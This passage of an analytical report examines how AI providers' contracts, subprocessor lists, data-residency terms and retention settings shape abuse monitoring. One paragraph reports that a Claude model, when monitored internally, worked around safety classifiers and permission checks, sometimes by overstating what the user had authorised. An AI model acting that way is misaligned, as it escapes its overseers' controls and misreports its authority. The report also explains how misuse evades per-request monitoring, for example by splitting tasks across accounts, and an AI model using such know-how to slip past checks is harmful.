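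These remedies give a provider only a weak financial reason to keep its promises. Losing a large customer, or its reputation among banks and law firms, would probably hurt it more than an arbitrator's award. The customer's position is even weaker on misuse detection. It could hardly claim that poor monitoring was a breach, because neither agreement promises monitoring of any particular quality.

### Who pays when someone misuses a model

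The agreements do affect misuse through customers' indemnities. Suppose a criminal uses a software company's product, built on an OpenAI model, to prepare the attack on the hospital, and the hospital sues OpenAI. Under the May 2025 agreement, the software company must defend OpenAI and cover its costs if the claim relates to the company's application. Anthropic's customers accept a similar duty for claims related to their inputs or to violations of the usage policy, except to the extent that Anthropic's violations of law caused the claim. The liability caps do not apply to these indemnities.

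This gives a software company a reason to check its own users, which the contracts otherwise leave mostly to its judgment. It also weakens the model provider's reason to check them, since someone else may pay for the harm. That could be a poor division of labour, because the provider can see patterns across many customers, while a small software company sees only its own. The incentive is probably modest, because the hospital would have to trace the attack and win its case, and a small company may not have the money to pay.

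Under its service terms, OpenAI protects API customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. The protection does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features.

Providers enforce their usage policies mainly by cutting off access. If one of a customer's users breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user, and may do so itself if the customer fails to act promptly. It can also suspend the customer's entire access for a policy violation or in a "Security Emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm. It normally gives notice first but may skip this where necessary. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer or user has violated its policies, and it accepts no liability for losses from a suspension.

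A cloud platform can also apply its own rules to other companies' models. SAMexpert reports that Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services now applies to every model customers deploy through its AI platform, Foundry, including third-party models. A usage policy can therefore affect far more businesses than a single buyer's demands could.

### What public buyers have changed

Powerful customers may be able to obtain terms that differ from the standard ones. One example is the version of OpenAI's agreement that the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, approved on 30 April 2026. It requires OpenAI to report data breaches within 72 hours and to get a signed agreement before making material changes to the terms. It also removes arbitration and the customer's indemnity. Bargaining power explains only part of this, because an addendum attributes the changes to procurement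 laws and regulations that conflict with OpenAI's usual terms.

The government's version keeps most of the safety permissions. OpenAI may still use content to prevent abuse and may keep abusive content after termination. The audit clause and the basic liability cap are the same, but the cap has added exceptions for matters such as fraud.

The main exception is the provider's power to suspend the service. The federal text no longer lists policy violations as a ground for suspension, leaving only legal requirements and security emergencies. It is not entirely clear that this ground is gone, since the addendum still refers to suspension for policy violations and makes it subject to the federal disputes process. The broad definition of an emergency would probably cover most serious misuse anyway. Even so, a large public buyer seems to have weakened one of the provider's tools for enforcing its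 safety rules.

Another addendum places safety duties on customers who use the version of OpenAI's service authorised under FedRAMP, the US government's security approval for cloud products. An agency or contractor that builds an application on this version must run OpenAI's moderation tool or an alternative and notify OpenAI if it detects notable spikes in severe abuse. A chat application must stick to set topics or trusted documents. If outside users can generate code with the application, the customer must monitor for misuse, and a person must review any generated code before it is used.

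This is a clear contractual duty to detect misuse, which should be rare if the externality argument is right. But it is a limited counterexample, because the customer has to report only to OpenAI and works for or with a government that already has strict security rules.

Schools have obtained less. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which cover kindergarten through grade 12, include a DPA with the same 15-day objection period, 48-hour breach notice and audit rights as Anthropic's standard DPA. Anthropic must also delete personal data within a reasonable time if a school requests it. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), material changes do not apply to a public school during a current order unless the school agrees in writing or the law requires them. The exception for combating harmful use remains, even though schools may submit pupils' discipline records and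 special education files.

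## Where prompts go, according to subprocessor lists and residency terms

A subprocessor list gives permission as well as information. Under OpenAI's DPA, the customer authorises OpenAI to use every company on the list, so each new name extends what OpenAI may do with personal data, subject to the customer's right to object. Older versions of the lists therefore show how the permitted routes for a prompt have changed.

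### How the lists have grown

OpenAI's subprocessor list included 12 outside companies on 30 April 2025 and 19 on 9 July 2026. Anthropic's list included 11 in July 2024. By July 2026 it included 20, according to a copy saved by ConductAtlas, two of which handle data only from consumer products.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
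| Outside companies | 12 | 19 | 11 | 20 |
| Cloud hosts, not counting Cloudflare | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Customer support | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderation, safety or abuse detection | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Some companies do more than one job and count in more than one row. Cloudflare mainly routes internet traffic for both providers.

Five of the seven subprocessors OpenAI added are cloud hosts: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, CoreWeave and Cerebras. Previously, Microsoft was the only one. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* attributes the change to a shortage of computing power. OpenAI had to stagger a model launch in February 2025 because it had run out of chips, and some months later it renegotiated its contract with Microsoft so it could buy capacity elsewhere. The number of countries where Microsoft may process data for OpenAI also rose from 16 to 23.

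All 12 companies on OpenAI's 2025 subprocessor list were still on it in 2026. Customers' objections don't seem to have led OpenAI to remove any, though they could have discouraged it from adding others. OpenAI's need for computing power probably shaped the list much more than its customers did.

Anthropic added 12 companies to its subprocessor list and removed three. A thread on the technology forum Hacker News, *Anthropic Subprocessor Changes*, reproduces a notice of 26 March 2026 announcing three additions, including Microsoft Azure. Other new subprocessors provide customer support from South Africa and Canada, web search, and a cloud for US government customers.

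Anthropic's list has become less precise about location. In 2024 it listed the United States for both Google and Amazon, and it now lists "Worldwide" for both. According to an Anthropic help page, which is somewhat more specific, the company may by default route customers' traffic to the US, Australia and selected countries in Europe and Asia. OpenAI names the countries for each cloud host, which is more useful to a bank that must assess where its clients' data may go.

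### Entries tied to safety

OpenAI's list includes two companies that moderate content, TaskUs in the Philippines and Accenture in the Philippines, Canada and the United States. A third company, Cinder, supplies a moderation platform. The April 2025 version listed Accenture only for customer support, so OpenAI has since given a second contractor permission to see flagged samples. People may now review more content, or OpenAI may only have wanted a backup supplier.

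The contractors' access to content depends on the product. For the API and ChatGPT Business, a plan for smaller organisations, they moderate customers' content. For ChatGPT Enterprise and the education plan, they moderate only GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users build. They review a private GPT only if the customer starts the review, for example when an employee reports it.

Outside moderators therefore appear not to see a large company's ordinary conversations, though they may see a small company's. This fits the prediction that customers with more bargaining power get more confidentiality. It doesn't show that OpenAI monitors large customers less, since its own staff and automated systems could review their conversations instead.

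Three entries do not apply to API customers with zero data retention (ZDR): Cinder, the data warehouse company Snowflake, and Confluent, which helps manage infrastructure. TaskUs and Accenture have no such exception, possibly because both also provide customer support, or because OpenAI makes an exception to ZDR for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. In either case, a ZDR customer cannot conclude from the list that no contractor will see its content.

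Cloudflare now hosts pages that OpenAI's customers create with ChatGPT Sites. Hosts may run security and safety classifiers on those pages and share the results with OpenAI.

Anthropic's subprocessor list has no entry for content moderation. It lists Sift, which was already there in 2024, and Arkose Labs, added later, for "fraud and abuse detection", which could cover fake accounts and stolen payment cards as well as dangerous prompts. Anthropic's own employees or affiliates probably review flagged prompts, since the company reserves the right to conduct safety reviews wherever it or its affiliates operate.

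In 2024 Anthropic also listed Retool for "user support, safety, monitoring". That entry was gone by 10 June 2026, when the tracking site StackPosture saved a copy of the list in *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026). Anthropic may have built a replacement or changed how it used Retool. Within the following month, Anthropic added Persona and Yoti, which verify the identity of consumer users.

### What a controller must know about the chain

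The European Data Protection Board concluded in Opinion 22/2024 that a controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor readily available, including those several steps down the chain. The Board adopted the opinion in October 2024 at the request of Denmark's data protection authority.

The controller must also verify that these companies offer sufficient guarantees, although how much it must check depends on the risk. It may start with information from its processor and investigate further if this seems incomplete or wrong. It does not have to collect every contract in the chain, but it remains responsible for the decision to use the companies.

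Published lists do not meet this standard. OpenAI and Anthropic give names, purposes and locations, but not a contact person or full address for each subprocessor. The Frankfurt bank would have to ask its software supplier for the missing details, and the supplier would have to ask the model provider.

Subprocessor lists can also refer to each other in a circle. Cloudflare is a subprocessor of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Cloudflare's own list of October 2025 names both as subprocessors for AI Gateway, a service that connects its customers to AI models. For the location of OpenAI's processing, Cloudflare refers readers to OpenAI's cloud providers. The entries concern different services, so the circular references don't mean that prompts travel in a circle. The bank needs to know which service its supplier uses to work out which entries matter.

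### Microsoft, Anthropic and the EU Data Boundary

Microsoft offers Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. When Microsoft introduced them in September 2025, customers had to opt in, and Anthropic processed their data under its own commercial terms. Microsoft's DPA and its promises about data location did not apply (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants*, 2025).

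Microsoft announced in December 2025 that Anthropic would become a subprocessor, and the change took effect on 7 January 2026. Microsoft's DPA then covered Claude in Copilot, and Microsoft switched the models on by default for most commercial customers. The models stayed off by default in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Norway and Switzerland. *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025), also from Office 365 for IT Pros, suggested that this was because Anthropic processed the data in the United States.

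In June 2026, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that, under the new contract, Copilot sent the data from Microsoft's Azure servers to Anthropic's servers at Amazon or Google, mainly in the United States. Claude was therefore outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA.

The default for European customers then changed in stages. According to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Microsoft enabled Claude by default in some Office applications from 4 May 2026, although Claude was still outside the boundary. A separate setting controlled this, and it was on by default for EU, EFTA and UK organisations that had joined after 25 March. Some older customers had a different default. An administrator who checked only the main Anthropic setting could have believed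 that Claude was off while employees were using it in Excel.

On 5 November, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Claude processing for EU and EFTA customers would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. He described Claude as off by default in those countries. Nine days later, Topedia Blog reported in *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Microsoft would switch Claude on from 9 December unless an administrator had disabled it.

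As of 5 December 2026, Claude remains off by default in the main setting for EU and EFTA customers, and its move into the boundary is due this month. If Microsoft changes the default before it completes the move, some European prompts could go to the United States for a few weeks without an administrator having turned Claude on.

Claude will also be turned on by default for British Copilot customers on 9 December, but the location where their data is processed will not change. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that the EU Data Boundary does not cover the UK and that Anthropic will process British customers' data in the United States.

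The difference between the EU and the UK is some evidence that data terms can change what providers do. Microsoft had made a contractual commitment about data location to its EU and EFTA customers, and it arranged for processing to move there. Lamanna presented the move as meaning that customers no longer had to choose between Claude and that commitment. But market size and political pressure could also explain the difference. The change also concerns only where Anthropic processes data, not how well anyone detects misuse.

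Microsoft treats some of Anthropic's most advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, differently. Anthropic requires data retention for these models, usually for up to 30 days. The models are off by default everywhere, and Microsoft's DPA does not cover the data that Anthropic stores. According to a June 2026 text from Microsoft, Anthropic acts as an "independent data processor" for these models, under its own terms and DPA.

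One employee could therefore use two Claude models in the same Microsoft application under two different DPAs. The customer would complain to Microsoft about a breach involving most Claude models, but would have to complain to Anthropic about one involving the models with data retention. The retention rule determined which contract applied in this case, because Microsoft kept its standard promises by excluding these models from them.

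### Buying Claude through a cloud platform

Companies can also buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft to build their own software. Who acts as the processor then depends largely on who runs the model.

Microsoft sells access to Claude through Foundry, but Anthropic runs the model. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and support site, Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and the interface under its own DPA. The answer adds that the Foundry documentation does not clearly explain how long Anthropic keeps data, so a buyer also needs Anthropic's terms.

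Microsoft shares customers' contact details and usage volume with Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore see how heavily a customer uses Claude even without looking at prompts, and unusual volume can be one sign of misuse.

OpenAI models on Azure work differently from Claude, although both are in Microsoft's catalogue. Microsoft hosts and operates the OpenAI models itself, offers them under its DPA, and promises that data does not leave Microsoft.

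Amazon and Google have generally run Claude on their own infrastructure and acted as the processor under their own data terms, so prompts do not normally go to Anthropic, which supplies the model. This can appeal to a bank that already trusts its cloud provider, but it leaves much of the abuse monitoring to that provider. The terms can vary by model, particularly where Anthropic requires data retention.

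The same Claude model may therefore come with a different processor, subprocessor list and set of people able to examine prompts, depending on where the customer bought it. A software company that tells its clients only that it "uses Claude" still needs to tell them who processes their data and who can examine their prompts.

### Storage in a region is not processing in a region

Data residency terms let a customer choose where a provider stores or processes the customer's data. Processing includes running the model on a prompt, which can happen in another country even if the stored copy stays in the country the customer chose.

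OpenAI offers API customers ten data residency regions. It both stores and processes content in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, though the Emirates region supports only a few models. It offers only storage in Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. If a Japanese hospital chose Japan, OpenAI would keep its saved files there but could process and temporarily store its prompts outside Japan.

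Direct customers can choose where Anthropic routes their traffic, but the company stores their data in the United States. Customers who want storage elsewhere can buy Claude through a cloud platform. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* presents this as a way to choose both where traffic is routed and where data is stored.

OpenAI's residency commitment covers only customer content, not "system data" such as account details, usage statistics and billing information. It also does not stop data from leaving the region when a user travels, or when the customer uses another company's product through OpenAI's service. With residency, eligible models released since 5 March 2026 cost 10% more.

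Turning on a single feature can also send data out of a region. Under Microsoft's terms, a customer that lets a model use Bing search results through Azure accepts that data will flow outside the customer's compliance and geographic boundary. A developer who turns on web search to improve answers could therefore undo the legal department's earlier choice of region.

Residency also affects abuse monitoring. To use any OpenAI region outside the United States, a customer needs approval for special abuse monitoring controls and must sign an amendment on retention. In most regions, the customer must use either Zero Data Retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring, a setting that keeps customer content out of abuse monitoring logs but still allows features that store data. OpenAI makes customers with either setting responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

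The likely reason is that ordinary monitoring logs would keep prompts outside the chosen region. If so, the choice of storage location also affects safety. A company in Singapore that may only want local storage must accept a setting that leaves OpenAI with fewer records to search if someone misuses the company's product. Customers elsewhere can choose the same settings for other reasons, but choosing storage outside the United States means that OpenAI keeps fewer records.

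Two things limit how much data residency weakens OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI must approve each customer, so it can refuse those that seem risky. In Europe, customers can also qualify for residency under two other settings that let OpenAI keep at least some content for safety checks. This suggests that the link between location and weaker monitoring is partly a design choice.

### What the lists leave out

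Subprocessor lists cover only companies that the provider engages. Many customers connect models to outside tools, such as a calendar or customer database, through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. OpenAI treats these servers as third-party services, which keep the data they receive under their own retention policies. OpenAI's list includes Merge, which supports connectors in ChatGPT, but not every application a customer might connect. An employee who links a model to a poorly secured tool can therefore send client data to a company that is not on any provider's list.

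Subprocessor lists can also omit companies that deal with the customer under their own terms. For example, Anthropic is not a Microsoft subprocessor when it acts as an independent processor in Copilot. Companies that receive data as controllers can be missing too, because they use the data for their own purposes. A provider may keep separate lists for separate businesses, as OpenAI does for its advertising tools.

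The lists also omit how much data each company receives. TaskUs's entry on OpenAI's list would be the same whether it reviewed ten samples a day or ten thousand. More moderation could improve safety but reduce confidentiality, and customers and researchers couldn't detect the increase from the list unless OpenAI added a contractor or changed an entry.

An entry also shows that a subprocessor is permitted to access data, not whether it does. A cloud host may store encrypted files that its staff never open, while a moderator reads content as part of the job. Microsoft says it may use AI subprocessors for tasks such as troubleshooting, which could involve customer content often or hardly ever. The bank would need access logs or technical documentation to find out, and a DPA does not usually entitle it to the logs.

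Past versions are often missing too. StackPosture notes that companies typically overwrite their lists, which removes the public record of who could handle data at an earlier date. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers subscribe to notices of changes, but a notice helps only customers who signed up in time and kept it. Outside trackers preserve some of the history, but they also record changes that don't affect which companies are listed. ConductAtlas recorded a change to Anthropic's page between 9 and 21 July 2026, though the same 20 companies were on it before and after. A bank investigating an old leak may have to rely on saved notices or trackers' copies to learn which companies could have held its data.

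## How retention settings limit what safety monitoring can see

A provider can check a prompt while the model answers it, without storing anything. But it needs stored records to compare the prompt with others from the past month, or to have an employee read it the next day. Retention settings determine which records exist, and therefore much of what abuse monitoring can find.

### OpenAI's settings

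OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API data to enforce its policies. It also stores "application state", the data that an API feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation. OpenAI can therefore leave a customer's content out of the logs and still store it as application state.

By default, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, with some exceptions, and people may read samples of flagged content. This applies to almost all API features, but OpenAI lists no log retention for speech transcription or its moderation tool.

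Customers that want OpenAI to store less of their data must apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR). Once OpenAI approves them, an administrator can choose one setting for the whole organisation and others for individual projects. OpenAI can also move a customer to a setting called Safety Retention.

| Setting | Content kept for safety checks | Who may read it | Content stored for features |
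|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and responses, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI staff and moderation contractors | Yes |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None | No one | Yes |
| Zero data retention | None | No one | Only for features that ZDR does not cover |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | OpenAI's reviewers | Same as under the customer's earlier setting |

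The exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material applies under every setting.

OpenAI's Responses API, which developers use to get answers from a model, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves this default in place, while ZDR turns storage off even if the developer's code enables it. A company that objects to any storage could therefore choose Modified Abuse Monitoring and still have a month of responses on OpenAI's servers.

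Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover every feature either. OpenAI may still store uploaded files, saved conversations, batch jobs and the work of its hosted agents, in many cases until the customer deletes them. It may also keep encrypted data derived from prompts for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, so that it can process repeated prompts with less computation.

This remaining storage probably helps safety less than the logs would. OpenAI's services agreement lets the company use customer content to prevent abuse, which might cover saved files. But files are saved only when a customer uses certain features, so they are an incomplete record, and someone planning misuse could avoid those features.

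### When OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention

OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for specific customers, after notifying them in writing. It can replace those settings with Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and people may read it. It treats unflagged content as before.

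Under the alternative, Private Retention, automated systems check encrypted records that OpenAI's staff cannot read unless the law requires it. OpenAI can impose this setting without suspecting severe risk, so a bank that has ZDR today can't be sure of having it for the next model.

These powers let OpenAI monitor one suspicious customer more closely without changing the terms for everyone. However, the change covers only later prompts, because OpenAI no longer has the earlier ones. The written notice could also warn a customer that is itself misusing the model. This is less of a problem if the misuse comes from one of the customer's users or someone with a stolen access key, who would probably never see the notice.

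### Anthropic's periods for ordinary and flagged content

Anthropic normally deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it keeps them for up to two years if a classifier flags them as violating the usage policy, and keeps the classifier's scores for up to seven years. In products that save conversations, such as Claude for Work, it keeps chats until the customer deletes them, then removes them from storage within 30 days.

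ZDR means something different at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, even if the customer has ZDR. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers. OpenAI would normally discard a ZDR customer's text after answering, even if its classifier flagged the text.

Anthropic's version therefore leaves investigators more data to examine, so customers get less privacy than the name suggests. A buyer would have to read the exceptions to compare the two offers.

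Anthropic's ZDR also doesn't cover some features. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days, and transcripts of its hosted agents until the customer deletes them. The API doesn't block ZDR customers from using these features, so a developer can give up the protection for some data without realising it. By contrast, under Anthropic's arrangement for American health data, the API returns an error when a customer requests most uncovered features. ZDR is not normally available for Covered Models, which Anthropic has designated as needing extra safeguards.

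### Google and Microsoft

Google's rules depend on both the model and the contract. For most of its own models, Google runs safety classifiers and may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if the classifiers detect suspicious activity, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Authorised employees may then read the prompts. This logging applies to customers who accepted Google's online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, who are typically larger, are exempt by default.

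Google has stricter rules for models that it considers more dangerous:

- For its own "Frontier Models", currently a version of Gemini 4 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's cloud environment. Only automated systems may examine the logs of customers with a Master Agreement.
- For other companies' "Advanced AI", which includes Claude Fable and several recent OpenAI models, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Google and the model's developer may both run automated checks on them. A customer can avoid the logging only if the developer offers ZDR for that model and approves the customer's project.

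The exemption for Master Agreement customers is good evidence that contracts can affect safety monitoring. If two companies sent the same suspicious prompts to the same Gemini model, Google could log one company's prompts but not the other's because they signed different agreements. The rules for Advanced AI suggest that contracts have limited influence, since a large customer needs the developer's approval as well as a good contract with Google.

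To get zero data retention from Google, a customer must avoid abuse logs and also turn off or avoid several features, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. For example, Google stores logs for up to three days when a model uses Google Search, and stores records for 30 days when a model uses Google Maps.

Microsoft separates automated review from human review for the OpenAI models it hosts. If its systems detect signs of abuse, they may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs. Other AI models usually review this sample without storing it. Microsoft does store content for human review, and employees can open it only one request at a time and with a manager's approval. Microsoft's current policy doesn't specify a storage period, but Singh (2025), replying to a customer on Microsoft's behalf in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy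 2025*, gave a figure of up to 30 days.

Microsoft's customers can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which removes the storage and human review but allows automated review to continue. If the automated review detects severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. A customer flagged by mistake may then have to choose between confidentiality and reliable access.

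### What monitoring can do without records

Safety classifiers can work in real time under all of these settings. For example, Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the classifiers and the company's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic when Anthropic grants ZDR for a Covered Model. They can block a plainly dangerous request before the model answers, which is probably the most useful thing monitoring can do about such a request.

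A real-time classifier can also examine the whole conversation, because when a provider doesn't store earlier messages, the customer's software usually has to resend them with each new one. ZDR mainly prevents the provider from connecting separate conversations, so a person trying to avoid detection can split a task across several.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that this is a serious gap. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that some harmful intentions become clear only across several interactions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that it is "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction and immediately discard it.

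Both companies made these statements while announcing products meant to solve the problem, so they had a reason to emphasise it. But OpenAI was also defending its decision to keep offering ZDR, and it had little commercial reason to invent a weakness in its existing checks.

Both companies give examples of misuse that is hard to see in one request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Others divide a campaign among several accounts or disguise it as research. Someone who steals a customer's access key may send requests that look normal individually but are unusual for that customer. To notice this, a provider needs to know how that customer normally uses the service.

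Stored text also lets a person check whether a classifier was right. A hospital's security team and an attacker may ask similar questions about the same software, and a reviewer who can read the surrounding text may be able to tell them apart. Without the text, the provider has to trust the classifier or ask the customer for an explanation.

Investigating an attack afterward depends most on how long the provider keeps records, since the victim may not discover it until after a 30-day limit has passed. Anthropic's two-year exception helps only if a classifier flagged something at the time. The exception is least useful for misuse that is hardest to detect in real time, because a classifier would probably not have flagged requests that each looked harmless.

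### Adding up weak signals

Many requests together can reveal misuse that a single request would not. Suppose that one account in 100,000 is preparing an attack, and that a classifier looks for a weak signal, such as a certain kind of technical question. The signal is 1.5 times as common in attackers' requests as in normal ones, so each request that shows it multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.5. If the requests are independent, *n* of them multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power *n*.

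| Requests showing the signal | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the account is misusing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.06% |
| 20 | about 3,300 | 3% |
| 40 | about 11 million | 99% |

A provider that examines requests one at a time is limited to the first row. Suspending a customer at that level would be unreasonable, since almost every suspension would be a mistake. At 20 requests, there are still about 30 innocent accounts for each guilty one, but a human reviewer could reasonably examine them all. At 40, the provider could be fairly confident without a reviewer, if the assumptions were correct.

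The provider also has to know that the requests come from the same attacker. If the attacker splits the 40 requests evenly across four accounts and the provider doesn't link the accounts, each stays at 0.06%.

The example favours the provider because every request shows the signal. If the signal instead appeared in 30% of an attacker's requests and 20% of normal ones, the ratio would still be 1.5, but each request without the signal would slightly lower the estimated chance of misuse. An attacker would make about 400 requests, on average, before that estimate reached 50%. With signals this weak, a provider that can look back over a month has a large advantage over one that can look back over only a day.

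The table also treats each request as independent evidence, which is an idealisation. A security consultant might make 40 similar technical requests in a day for one legitimate reason, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single request. Simply multiplying the odds would give a 99% probability that the consultant was an attacker. Real systems have to allow for this dependence between requests, so they will need more evidence than the table suggests.

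The provider can do this calculation without keeping any text, using only a score for each request or a running total for each account. Anthropic keeps classifier results for zero data retention (ZDR) customers, so it could in principle already do this for them. According to its documentation, OpenAI excludes "customer content" from ZDR customers' logs, but it seems to treat classifier outputs as metadata, so it may be able to keep scores too. ZDR is therefore less of an obstacle to cross-request monitoring than its name implies, provided the classifier measured the right signal.

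Scores are much less useful when the provider learns something new. If it discovers a new attack method in June, it can't run a new classifier on text it discarded in May. It also can't see that several harmless-looking pieces of code fit together into one harmful program, because a separate score for each piece doesn't record how they relate. And if a customer disputes a suspension, the provider can't re-examine the text to check whether the scores were wrong.

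Some options fall between keeping full text and keeping only scores. For its Frontier Models, Google Cloud creates "anonymized shingles" and analyses patterns of use. In computer science, shingles are short overlapping fragments of text that help a program find near-copies. They could probably reveal hundreds of variations of one prompt, but they would be less useful for understanding what the sender wanted.

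### Cases found through stored records

Anthropic's threat reports are the best evidence that providers use stored records to find misuse. In 2025, Anthropic described how its investigators caught a paid political influence operation and other misuse, and said it had banned the accounts. The investigators used classifiers to check individual requests and responses, and other tools to summarise large volumes of conversations and find patterns. The summarising tools need stored conversations, so they would not have worked if Anthropic had discarded each conversation immediately.

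Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group used AI to automate much of its work against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic could describe the group's targets, how it divided work between people and AI, and how it responded when security software detected its tools. Investigators probably could not have learned this much from isolated requests.

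In another case in the report, criminals who broke into several companies took AI API keys, and one of the criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the standard retention period is 30 days, an investigator who noticed the activity near the end could still have read the beginning. If the key had belonged to a customer with ZDR, the investigator would have had only the classifier results and whatever the classifiers had flagged.

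According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from intelligence partners and public sources as well as stored records. For example, a security company might find an attacker's server and report it to Anthropic. Stored records would then help with the investigation rather than the detection, and might reveal other victims or related accounts.

A provider also learns less from the cases it finds when it has little detail about them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. The company had banned more accounts than these but included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Retention may not explain the missing detail, but shorter retention would presumably leave fewer cases to study.

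These reports have weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic chose the cases, and it benefits if customers believe retention is necessary. Almost all the cases in the 2026 report involved its less advanced models. The only one that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model concerned distillation (training another model on its outputs). The cases therefore support Anthropic's ordinary retention better than its stricter rule for Covered Models. Detection rates for similar customers with and without ZDR would be much stronger evidence than selected successes.

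OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message revealed a harmful intention. OpenAI also ran the tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all of these tests, but the improvement came at least partly from the model itself, so the results don't show how much the combined signals contributed. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk. A provider could do this by storing the flag without any conversation text.

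Monitoring can also catch misbehaviour by the model itself. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions, so a reviewer who read 1,000 completions chosen at random would probably have found none. Anthropic did not need a customer's agreement to look at so many completions because it was monitoring its own use.

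## The 2026 dispute over keeping prompts for 30 days

In June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable models without a zero data retention (ZDR) option. By September, it was offering ZDR on those models to some customers. Anthropic had already chosen a monitoring practice and publicly explained why the practice was needed, so the dispute offers evidence on whether buyers can change how a provider looks for misuse.

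### Anthropic's rule of 9 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 became the first Covered Models when Anthropic released them on 9 June. Anthropic uses this term for models whose abilities in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity would make misuse more dangerous. Both are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, and let only approved partners use Mythos 5. It has since designated versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both as Covered Models.

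Anthropic required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for these models on every platform, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Nothing changed for customers that already allowed retention. Direct customers with ZDR had to turn on retention in any workspace where they wanted to use the new models, and customers on Microsoft's cloud needed a separate subscription. Other workspaces kept ZDR and could keep using older models.

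The analyst firm Forrester told clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that the requirement overrode existing agreements. It warned that a customer with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) DPA lost that protection for anything it sent to the new models and could not opt out. But Anthropic kept its promise for the models customers were already using and declined to extend it to new ones. A ZDR customer therefore probably had little basis for claiming a breach of contract, although its negotiated term was worth less once the best model fell outside it.

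Anthropic's main reason for keeping prompts was that some attacks, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, become visible only across many requests. It also wanted to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* in iTnews. In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic added that attackers had used compromised accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them. It had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

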